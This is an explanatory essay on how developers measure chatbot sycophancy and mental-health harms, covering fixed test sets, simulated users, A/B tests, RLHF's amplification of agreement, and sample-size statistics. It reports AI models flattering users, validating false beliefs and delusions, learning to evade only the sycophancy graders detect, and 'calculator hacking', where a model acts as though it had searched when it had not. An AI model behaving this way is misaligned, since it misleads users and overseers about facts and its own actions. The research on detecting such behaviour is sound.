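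By August 2025, OpenAI was reporting results from a sycophancy evaluation. The GPT-5 System Card gives scores for replies to a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke a bad response. Lower scores are better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 (64% lower) and its reasoning model 0.040. OpenAI also graded a random sample of replies from early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paying users.

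Sycophancy fell by a similar amount on the fixed set and in real conversations, which is encouraging. But OpenAI had also scored replies for sycophancy during training and used the scores as a reward signal. If the training and test graders missed similar kinds of sycophancy, GPT-5 could have learned to avoid only the kinds they detected. Grading real conversations in the same way would not reveal this.

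Some sycophancy has little to do with stated opinions. A user may describe a quarrel hoping to hear that they were right, and the chatbot may flatter them by saying so. Researchers call this social sycophancy and test for it by comparing chatbots' responses with people's. Futurism's *Calling a Spade a Shovel* describes one such benchmark, based on 4,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. When the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, chatbots sided with the poster 42% of the time.

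*Are you the asshole?* reports similar research on more than 3,000 requests for advice. Over 800 people approved of the advice-seeker's actions 39% of the time, while 11 language models did so 86% of the time. Even the most critical model, Mistral-7B, approved 77% of the time. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. According to Fortune, a Stanford study of sycophancy published in *Science* covered models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

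These comparisons are informative, but people who judge strangers on Reddit may be too harsh. A chatbot might also be lenient towards everyone, which is a different fault from siding with whoever is talking to it. Rewriting each story from the other person's point of view could separate the two. A lenient chatbot would excuse the same behaviour in both versions, whereas a sycophantic one would change its verdict on who was at fault.

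### Difficult conversations from real use

A developer can test a new model on conversations in which an earlier model replied badly, instead of inventing prompts. The developer removes identifying details and cuts each conversation off just before the bad reply. The new model then writes its own reply, and a grader checks it against the company's policy.

OpenAI's Production Benchmarks do roughly this for forbidden content. OpenAI built them around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. Such conversations contain the half-finished sentences, changes of subject and odd requests that test writers tend not to think of. They also include failures that nobody predicted, as long as someone noticed them afterwards.

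However, a test set drawn from the old version's failures is biased, because it contains many of that version's weaknesses and few of the new version's. Suppose each version fails on a different 1% of conversations. The old version will do terribly on a set made from its own failures and the new version will do perfectly, even though the two fail equally often. The set can also miss a regression in conversations that the old version handled well, because those conversations were left out.

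OpenAI's factuality tests show one way to guard against this. One test set contains conversations in which users of earlier models flagged a factual error, a choice that should favour a newer model. But OpenAI also tests on fact-heavy conversations from ordinary traffic and on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. If the improvement had come only from the choice of conversations, it should have been much larger on the flagged set than on the others.

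### Simulated users

Unlike a fixed transcript, a user simulation can respond to what the new model writes. The tester gives a language model a character to play, such as a lonely student who has begun to believe that strangers are sending them messages. This simulated user writes an opening message and then responds to each of the chatbot's replies, for as many turns as the tester wants. Afterwards, a grader examines the whole conversation.

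The advantage is that small faults can build on each other. If the chatbot slightly validates the student's belief in its second reply, the student can return with a stronger version, and the grader can see whether the chatbot goes along with that too.

OpenAI tests its models this way on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, using deliberately difficult simulated users. In August 2026, it found a statistically significant decline in GPT-5.6 Sol's performance on self-harm in these simulations, but not in its live tests. According to OpenAI figures reported by Digital Trends, the company's newer models followed policy in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

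The 99% refers to individual replies, not whole conversations. If each reply independently had a 1% chance of breaking policy, a conversation with 40 replies would have a 33% chance of at least one violation. The true figure is probably lower, because violations tend to cluster in the conversations that go badly. But a user in a crisis has only one conversation, so the share of conversations without a serious failure matters at least as much as the share of good replies.

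Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, published a much larger independent evaluation on 31 August 2026. It ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 variants of models from several companies. The simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Grader models then scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with over 30 clinical experts.

The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of these conversations, depending on the model. For GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, the range was 69% to 82%. The newer models also almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They did less well in unclear cases, for example when a user asked for help with a story whose details suggested it was about the user's own suicide. A test that included only obvious emergencies would have made them look safer than they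 were.

Transluce used the same characters with every model, so its comparisons are partly paired. The pairing is weaker than with fixed prompts, because conversations can diverge after the first reply. The 50,000 conversations are also not independent samples of human behaviour, because they reuse 157 characters. More conversations with the same characters would give a more precise estimate of how a model treats those characters, but would not show how it treats people unlike them.

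Simulations also depend on whether the simulated users behave like real ones. A language model may make someone in distress too articulate, or have them state a delusion so plainly that any chatbot would recognise it. Transluce checked its simulated users with human labels and with anonymised data from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. The companies' cooperation made the test more realistic, but that realism depends partly on the data they chose to provide.

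Most mental health tests have focused on emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) argues that this leaves a gap, since people also ask chatbots about everyday stress, difficult relationships and how to support someone else. OpenAI released MentalHealthBench on 23 September 2026 to try to fill that gap. The benchmark uses written conversations instead of a simulated user who responds to the model.

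Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* describes a set of 1,215 synthetic conversations, of which 53.5% are not acute, 18.2% are highly serious and 28.3% are emergencies. More than 80 licensed psychologists and psychiatrists took part. For each conversation, two specialists independently wrote criteria for a good reply and a third reviewed them. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, depending on its clinical importance.

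Criteria specific to each conversation improve on a general instruction to be empathetic and safe. Referring someone to a crisis line is right in an emergency but out of place after a bad day at work. But a weighted total can let strengths offset a serious failure. If a reply earns 8 points for warmth and 6 for practical advice but loses 10 for missing a warning sign, its total is still positive, at 4. It would make sense to report serious failures separately.

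OpenAI wrote the benchmark, used its own GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader, and published the results. Diario TI rightly treats the scores as OpenAI's own findings rather than independent clinical validation. The benchmark is open, so others can at least repeat the test with a different grader.

### Why a hard set does not give a rate

OpenAI warns that error rates on its difficult test sets are not representative of average traffic. A chatbot that fails on 20% of such a set does not fail in anything close to 20% of conversations. It can also improve on the set while failing more often in actual use.

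Suppose that difficult conversations make up 1% of traffic. The old version fails on 20% of them and on 0.1% of the rest. The new version fails on 10% of the difficult ones and on 0.4% of the rest. Per 100,000 conversations, the old version fails in 200 difficult ones and 99 ordinary ones, 299 in all. The new version fails in 100 difficult ones and 396 ordinary ones, 496 in all. A test set containing only difficult conversations would show failures halving, even though users encounter about two-thirds more of them overall.

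To estimate how often a fault occurs, a developer needs a representative sample of conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a simple way to get one before release. They took random conversations between users and an existing OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader then counted the replies with each fault. Since the conversations were a random sample of ordinary traffic, the share of replies with a given fault was a prediction of how often it would occur after release.

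The researchers compared these predictions with what happened after several GPT-5-series releases. For faults whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they checked whether each method had predicted the direction of the change. Predictions from the random conversations were right 92% of the time. Predictions from OpenAI's hard prompts, which also come from real traffic, were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. There were few comparisons, and most were retrospective, but this is still the most direct evidence available that a hard set can be a poor guide to what users will experience.

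The method's predictions for GPT-5.4, which the researchers fixed before looking at the outcomes, were no more accurate overall than assuming that each fault would stay as common as it had been in the previous model. This was partly because many rates had hardly changed. The worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of that error to differences between the test software and the live product.

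The method also tests only one new reply per conversation. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in early experiments with several turns, which is surprising given the evidence about long conversations. The real conversations may already have contained enough history. Faults that develop slowly may also be too rare to affect the overall rates, in which case user simulations are still the better way to find them.

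Even with a representative sample, evaluators still have to decide what to count. The 19 categories that Sheahan and Carroll list for this work include emotional reliance, self-harm and fabricated facts, but not sycophancy by name. If no grader checks for sycophancy, evaluators can't estimate how common it is, even from a million conversations, unless an open-ended audit happens to notice it.

Outsiders without access to OpenAI's conversations can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues found that predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would have more of a given fault, they were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but not good enough to settle a close comparison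 between two versions.

Even a large sample of conversations can still miss very rare faults. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that with 100,000 conversations, a fault must occur in about 3 of every 100,000 replies to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Developers still need deliberately difficult prompts to look for rarer faults, although the results cannot show how often users will encounter those faults.

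## Why users can prefer worse behaviour

An A/B test avoids some problems of a fixed test set because real users write their own messages and talk for as long as they like. But a more flattering chatbot can still win, because clicks and return visits don't measure whether the new version treats users better.

### What ratings and return visits record

A thumbs-up records that someone liked a reply enough to click the button. Clicking is optional, so the approval rate depends heavily on who clicks. Suppose 1,000 replies receive 20 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 67%. If a new version opens its replies with a compliment and ten more people click thumbs-up as a result, approval rises to 75%, even if the advice is unchanged.

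Users also rate a chatbot's response before they know how things turned out. Someone who asks for help with an angry email to their boss can tell right away whether the draft sounds good, but can't find out whether sending it was wise until they've sent it.

In a side-by-side comparison, the user chooses between two replies to the same message, which makes this fairer than comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from different conversations. But people who ask a question often don't know the answer, so they may pick the reply that sounds more confident or agrees with what they already believed.

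Return rate is the share of users who come back within a day or a week. It covers everyone, including people who never rate anything, and it records what they do rather than what they say. But someone may come back because yesterday's advice worked, because it failed and they need another attempt, or because they have come to depend on the chatbot for reassurance. The metric counts all of these visits equally. It can also fall when the chatbot improves. If the old version needed three visits to fix a spreadsheet and the new one needs only one, the new version gets two fewer visits.

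### Experiments with flattering chatbots

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports the largest experiments on whether flattery raises these measures. The Stanford study first tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and found that the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. The researchers then ran three randomised experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to test how people respond to this kind of approval.

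In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They then read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of that person's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot was sycophantic, endorsing users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other was not. The table shows the effect of the sycophantic chatbot in this live experiment, on 7-point scales.

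| What participants reported | Effect of sycophancy | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +0.43 | 0.23 to 0.62 |
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | +0.45 | 0.22 to 0.68 |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |

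If a company ran this experiment as an ordinary A/B test, ratings and return visits would give it roughly the information in the first four rows. It would miss the last two because companies don't ask users questions such as whether they still intend to apologise to their sister.

Sycophantic replies affected judgement more in the imagined disputes, where they increased participants' belief that they were right by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other, compared with 25% in the live chat. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, and 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an affirming one. This analysis was exploratory, but it is useful because it draws on what participants wrote rather than only on how they rated themselves.

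These numbers may not apply directly to a product update. The chatbots either endorsed users' actions or disapproved of them, with no neutral version, whereas the two versions in an A/B test usually differ much less. The figure for using the chatbot again is based on what people said they intended to do, which may differ from what they would do. In the live experiment, nobody established who had been in the wrong, so some participants may have become more confident of something true. Still, random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute the differences to the chatbots' replies.

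Participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Cheng and colleagues also told some people that a reply came from a human and others that the same reply came from an AI. Those who were told it came from an AI rated the source lower and trusted it less, but the reply affected their judgement just as much. So even a low rating does not show that a reply did little harm.

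Sometimes users don't notice the difference. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to debug two programs, each with four planted errors. Each student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other. Both chatbots received the same information about the student's misconceptions, but the highly sycophantic one validated them while the other corrected them.

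The students did significantly worse with the sycophantic chatbot. They relied on unhelpful advice in 47.4% of their interactions with it, compared with 3% with the other chatbot. Yet they rated the two as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. The researchers had made the chatbots handle mistakes as differently as they could, but 17 of the 24 students said they had noticed no difference.

With 24 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in ratings. But if the ratings were equal, an A/B test would show no change, and the company would get no warning. The students could not easily check the advice against the right answer, and neither can most people who ask a chatbot for help.

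Ordinary use also provides some evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations with Claude, which is made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. It looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead users to believe something false, adopt value judgements that were not their own, or act against their own values. One example is a chatbot that confirms a user's belief that others are persecuting them. Another is a chatbot that writes someone's romantic messages word for word, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, which the user sends almost unchanged.

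Severe disempowerment potential was rare in a sample of 1.5 million conversations. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had higher thumbs-up rates than the baseline for all three kinds of risk.

This comparison is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would be. The flagged conversations were more often about relationships and other personal matters, and people may give more thumbs-up in such conversations. Users may also have been right to be pleased, since the researchers mostly measured the risk of harm rather than harm itself. But they did find users who sent messages drafted by Claude and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". If those users had given the draft a thumbs-up when it appeared, it would still have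 counted as a success in the data.

### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

When developers train a model on people's preferences, a mild preference for agreement can give the model a strong tendency to agree. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model fitted to people's choices between pairs of replies.

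Their argument concerns prompts in which the user states or implies something false. Some replies endorse the false belief and others don't. Training chooses a new distribution of replies, π, that maximises

E[*r*] − (1/*β*) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here *r* is the reward and π₀ is the base model's distribution of replies. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution has moved from π₀. *β* sets how much weight training gives to reward relative to staying close to the base model.

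The exact solution multiplies the old probability of each reply by *e*^(*βr*), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the base model endorses the false belief with probability *p*, training changes that probability by

*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*

where *m*₁ is the average of *e*^(*βr*) among endorsing replies, *m*₀ is the average among the others, and *Z* is the average over all replies. Agreement with the false belief therefore increases exactly when *m*₁ is greater than *m*₀.

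For example, suppose that people choose the endorsing reply over the correction 60% of the time. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model of such choices, the endorsing reply's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If all endorsing replies share one reward and all corrections share the lower one, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by 1.5^*β*. A base model that endorsed the false belief 20% of the time would then do so 36% of the time at *β* = 2 and 65% of the time at *β* = 5, even though people's preference for endorsement stayed at 60%.

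When *β* is small, endorsement rises if endorsing replies have a higher average reward than corrections, and falls if they have a lower one. When *β* is large, a few replies with very high rewards can outweigh the rest. Suppose every correction has a reward of 0.5, while endorsing replies have a reward of 0 nine times out of ten and 3 otherwise, for an average of 0.3. At *β* = 0.1, the rate of endorsement falls slightly, from 20% to 19.8%. At *β* = 2, it rises to 79%. A developer could therefore test the reward with light training, see no increase in sycophancy, and then get a large increase by training harder.

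The same thing can happen without further training if a developer has the model write several replies and shows the user the one with the highest reward. If replies that endorse the false belief always have higher rewards than replies that correct it, and the model endorses it 20% of the time, picking the highest-reward reply of five will produce an endorsement 67% of the time.

These results assume that the reward stays fixed and that training finds the best possible distribution of replies for every prompt, which real training only approximates. The base model must also sometimes write both kinds of reply. If it almost always corrects a particular false belief, *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero and training has very little agreement to amplify. The formula covers agreement with false beliefs, so it doesn't directly apply to praise for a bad poem.

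The argument applies only if the reward favours endorsement, which depends on the feedback. Shapira and colleagues found in computational experiments that such reward gaps were common and predicted the direction in which behaviour changed. They propose penalising agreement in the reward just enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. This would leave in place any sycophancy the base model already had.

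In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta examined what people reward when they choose between replies. They used a grader model to score how agreeable replies were in three public datasets of human preferences. They also classified each user's claim by whether agreeing with it was appropriate.

People showed only a weak preference for agreement in three datasets. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from paid crowdworkers, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which surveyed people in five countries to study differences in values. In all three, the two replies were most often equally agreeable.

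Much of this preference was also reasonable. The gap was over 14 points for valid factual claims in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their data weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement.

That conclusion seems right for the average, but less reassuring for A/B tests. The preference for agreement with invalid claims about moral and interpersonal matters was strongest in Chatbot Arena, where the gap was 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is also the closest of the three to how companies compare versions, because its voters, like users in a side-by-side test, write their own messages and vote for whichever reply they like.

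The results also fit the formal argument fairly well. Excluding ties, people in HH-RLHF chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time, almost the same as in the 60-to-40 example. This figure can't be put straight into the formula, because many of those users were right. But a reward model could learn from those cases to reward agreement in general, including agreement with users who are wrong.

Replacing people with grader models does not necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values that might lead a grader to favour sycophancy, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with the emphasising rubrics agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. The effect was modest, and the researchers had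 chosen the values to produce it. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

Personalisation had the largest effect. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. Even a conversation with a different person increased it, while a long analytical text slightly reduced it. A company could therefore remove all sycophancy from its preference data and still reintroduce some by giving the model a profile of the user.

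### Why a second test on the same measure does not help

When a developer trains a model to get a high score, the score can rise because the replies have become better or because the model has learned to raise it in some other way. Repeating the same measure can't show which happened, but a second measure with different weaknesses can help. The A/B test of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o had this problem because it counted thumbs-up clicks, which the update's training had rewarded.

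Testing on new users helps guard against a model that has learned to please only the particular people who supplied its training data, but not against errors that both groups share. If both groups like flattery, the new users will also favour flattering responses, and the test will miss the problem.

For example, suppose each candidate model has usefulness *u* and flattery *f*, both measured relative to the average candidate, and engagement is *u* + *f*. Suppose also that flattery harms users, so the true benefit is *u* − 2*f*. If *u* and *f* vary independently across candidates, with the same distribution, a candidate one point above average on engagement will, on average, be half a point above average on each. Its expected benefit is therefore 0.5 − 1, or half a point below average. Another engagement test would correctly confirm that the candidate is one point more engaging. If flattery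 did less harm, making the true benefit *u* − 0.5*f*, the same candidate's expected benefit would be a quarter of a point above average, but the engagement data would look the same.

Companies now also use engagement to choose which models to test. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta built to predict the results of its A/B tests. Each live test takes seven days and uses up traffic, which limits how many a team can run, so it helps to know in advance which models are worth testing.

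The system uses a classifier trained on logged conversations to predict whether a user will return within six hours. Each candidate model replies to 4,832 fixed prompts, and the classifier scores the replies. A formula then predicts the change in engagement over the live test from the difference between the candidate's and the current version's scores, along with a few other facts, such as whether the candidate belongs to a more or less capable tier of models.

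Meta fixed the formula and then checked its predictions against 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, each between one candidate and its control. The formula predicted a definite change in 75 cases. The live tests showed a significant change in 68, and the formula had predicted the right direction in 58 of these. This gives a precision of 77.3% (58/75), a recall of 85.3% (58/68) and an F1 score, which combines the two, of 81.1%. The formula never predicted a rise where the live test showed a significant fall, or the reverse. The classifier's score alone had an F1 of 34.3% and got the direction wrong 31 times.

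The system's F1 was 97.1% when the two models came from different tiers, but 66.7% when they came from the same tier. Meta uses the system to choose between training checkpoints and between system prompts, and most of those comparisons are within a tier. The overall F1 is 63.0% when each of the eight experiments counts equally. The system is still a useful predictor of engagement, but the headline figure probably overstates how well it performs in routine use.

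None of these figures measure whether users benefit. Li and colleagues write that "Engagement is not user welfare". They point out that a six-hour return does not show whether someone came back because the assistant was useful or because it was not. They say that Meta does not train models on the classifier's score or use it to decide launches.

Choosing which candidates to test is a form of optimisation. If a team makes 20 checkpoints, tests the three with the highest predicted engagement and launches the one with the highest measured engagement, it has selected for engagement twice. A more accurate predictor makes the two stages agree more often, and the team may mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

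A further risk is that a company will keep only the offline evaluations that best predict A/B results, and so discard the ones that could reveal problems with those results. Meta compared its system with five other evaluators already in use, a mixture of model judges and rule-based checks. On a shared set of 157 contrasts, its system had an F1 of 72.4%, the best of the others had 46.7%, and one had zero. Meta's system is the better choice for predicting engagement. But a good test for sycophancy would also do badly in this comparison if it gave low scores to flattering models that users liked.

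### When users are right

Companies should still pay attention to what users like. People usually stop using a tool that wastes their time, so a fall in return rate after an update is a good reason to suspect that something has gone wrong. Meta's results also hint that engagement partly reflects real value. In an earlier group of five experiments, a model's capability tier accounted for most of the system's success in predicting whether engagement would rise or fall. Meta hasn't published the details of the formula, but the more capable models were probably the more engaging ones.

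Users also complain about flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, searched the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT for 73 terms related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts from the second half of 2025, with about 140,000 comments. Some users found the praise irritating, and one described inwardly screaming at the chatbot after every reply to just answer the question. Others worried that the flattery made people think too highly of themselves or encouraged them to cut off friends.

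Some of these users had devised sensible tests, such as proposing bad business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, pretending to be somebody else, or asking Claude or Gemini the same question. Their memories were less reliable. One user remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and said the flattery began after May, roughly the opposite of what OpenAI and most other observers reported.

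The researchers searched for terms related to flattery, so the posts can't show how common these complaints are among users, but they do show that the preference for sycophancy has limits. Noshin and colleagues also cite an experiment in which sycophancy combined with a very friendly manner reduced trust because people found it insincere. Cheng's team found weaker evidence of this in one of its experiments. Sycophantic replies increased people's trust in the chatbot's integrity, but a warm, human-like style made that increase smaller.

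The evidence seems to conflict, perhaps because users notice some behaviours more easily than others. The Reddit complaints often concern stock phrases, such as praise at the start of every reply, which become obvious with repetition. Bo's chatbots differed mainly in whether they agreed with students' mistakes, and few students noticed. A company that relied on complaints might therefore remove the praise but leave the agreement with users' mistakes, which probably does more harm.

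Some users want affirmation and have good reasons for it. Noshin's team found people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation who said affirmation helped them, and the team argues against eliminating it entirely. Sharma's team acknowledges that users could rate disempowering conversations highly because they have a lasting wish to defer to someone else. A company that overrides these preferences because it thinks it knows better than its users is being paternalistic and may be wrong.

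*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper arguing for language models optimised for users' well-being, tries to avoid this problem. It proposes that companies offer at least one widely available mode that aims at long-term well-being instead of immediate approval, and let users choose it. Users could ask the chatbot to act as a concierge that does what they request, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The coach would have to explain its objections, and the user could overrule it.

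Letting users choose a coach is a good answer to the charge of paternalism, but it only partly solves the problem with A/B tests. The users who choose one are probably those who already suspect they need criticism. Everyone else would keep the default, and the company would still need a way to tell whether an update had made the default worse.

The objection is also weaker for some kinds of behaviour than for others. Users' preferences are usually the best standard for how warm a chatbot's tone should be. But when users prefer a reply that endorses a false belief about their medication, accuracy is a better standard, because they presumably asked in order to find out the truth. A company can correct the false belief without deciding for users how they ought to live.

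### Evidence on longer-term effects

Ratings would be less of a problem if companies also knew how people fared later. Anderson and colleagues cite research in which people readily took personal advice from chatbots but their well-being did not improve. They suggest measuring delayed outcomes such as regret and progress towards a person's own goals. Companies rarely do this because it requires following up with people after the conversation, and the results arrive too slowly to be convenient for training.

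In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported a randomised experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT over four weeks. The researchers assigned people to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less.

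The researchers did not randomise how much people used the chatbot, so this does not show that heavy use made anyone lonelier. Lonely people may have used it more, or something else, such as losing a job, may have increased both loneliness and use. The researchers did randomly assign voices and types of conversation, so the experiment can support causal claims about those. But every group used a chatbot, so it can't show how people would have fared without one. It also didn't compare a more sycophantic version with a less sycophantic one.

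If the heaviest users are on average lonelier and more dependent, a company can't take a rise in daily use as a sign that people are doing well, whether heavy use causes these problems or results from them.

A more direct test would ask users in both arms of an A/B test the same questions about loneliness, dependence and regret several weeks after they began using their version. Random assignment would support a causal comparison between the versions. But people whom a chatbot has talked out of apologising after a quarrel may report no regret, since Cheng's participants became surer that they were right after talking to a sycophantic chatbot. It would help to ask the other person in the quarrel as well.

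## What the statistics of an A/B test can hide

An A/B test can miss a serious regression even when it measures the right outcome. A company might count users who show signs of psychosis, or who regret taking the chatbot's advice, rather than thumbs-up clicks. But the test may include too few people or end too soon, or the old version may already have had the same fault.

### How many users a test needs

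Researchers plan the size of a test around its significance level and power. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when the two versions are the same. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a particular size. The usual choices are a significance level of 5% and a power of 80%, so even a properly planned test has a one in five chance of missing a real difference of the size it was designed to detect.

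Let *p*₁ be the share of users in the control arm who have some outcome, and *p*₂ the share in the treatment arm. The number of users needed in each arm is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many users, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

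Severe harms are rare, so even a large relative increase in them is a tiny difference in percentage points. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The table shows how many users a test would need in each arm to detect an increase from these rates.

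| Increase in the new version | From 0.07% | From 0.15% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rate doubles | 34,000 | 16,000 |
| Rate rises by half | 112,000 | 52,000 |
| Rate rises by a tenth | 2.4 million | 1.1 million |

Among the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time, a rise of a tenth would mean 56,000 more people showing signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI had enough users to test for such a rise, since two arms of 2.4 million people each would include only 0.6% of them. But the test would also expose 2.4 million people to a possibly harmful version, and about 165 of them would show signs because of it, far fewer than if OpenAI launched the same version to everyone without noticing the rise.

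Some users would show signs of psychosis or mania with either version. Random assignment puts similar numbers of them in each arm, so the difference between the arms can show the new version's effect.

A small test may well find no cases of a rare harm. If the harm affects a share *p* of users, the chance that *n* independent users include no cases is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after finding no cases among *n* users, one can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. With no cases among 3,000 users, one still can't rule out a rate of about 0.1%, or 800,000 people among 800 million. OpenAI's estimate for the version people were already using was lower, at 0.07%, and at that rate a group of 3,000 would contain no cases about 12% of the time.

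These idealised calculations assume that the company identifies every case correctly. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change its figures, and that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of real cases. Suppose a detector finds 80% of real cases and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users. At a true rate of 0.07%, about 64% of the users it flags would be false positives. Detecting a doubling of the true rate would then take about 92,000 users per arm instead of 34,000.

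Reviewing the flagged conversations by hand would remove some false alarms, but experts don't always agree with one another. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

### Harm in a small group

An update can seriously harm a few users while barely changing the average. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with the old version, and the new one lowers satisfaction to 60% among the 2.5% of users who ask about a chronic illness. If nobody else is affected, overall satisfaction falls by only half a percentage point, to 79.5%. Detecting that fall would take about 101,000 users per arm.

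Within the affected group, the fall is 20 points, and detecting it takes only 79 people per arm. The group makes up 2.5% of users, so the company needs about 3,200 users per arm to include 79 of them. The experiment can therefore be about 32 times smaller if the company knows which group to check.

Gains elsewhere can also hide the fall completely, as they can on a fixed test set. If satisfaction among everyone else rose from 80% to 80.6%, overall satisfaction would rise slightly, no matter how many users the test included.

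The company should define the group using information from before the test. Suppose it instead compares users who discuss their feelings during the test, and the new version encourages many contented people to do so. Average satisfaction among these users in the treatment arm could rise even if the new version helped nobody, because contented people would make up a larger share of them.

Companies often can't identify the people at risk in advance. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some studies suggest 5% to 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking. This is at least 70 times the share of ChatGPT users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A group chosen by existing symptoms would therefore leave out most of the people who might develop them.

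An analyst who doesn't know which group to examine may try many, which carries the same risk of false alarms as checking many categories of a fixed test set. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of groups, so with 20 groups a 5% level becomes 0.25%. In the illness example, each arm would then need about 150 affected people instead of 79, or 6,000 users in total.

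That is a reasonable requirement for examining 20 groups, and even 1,000 groups would need a total of only about 9,600 users per arm. But smaller groups require many more users overall, because halving a group's share of users doubles the total the company needs. The fall of 20 points is also unusually large. Detecting a fall of 5 points in the same group would take about 44,000 users per arm before any correction.

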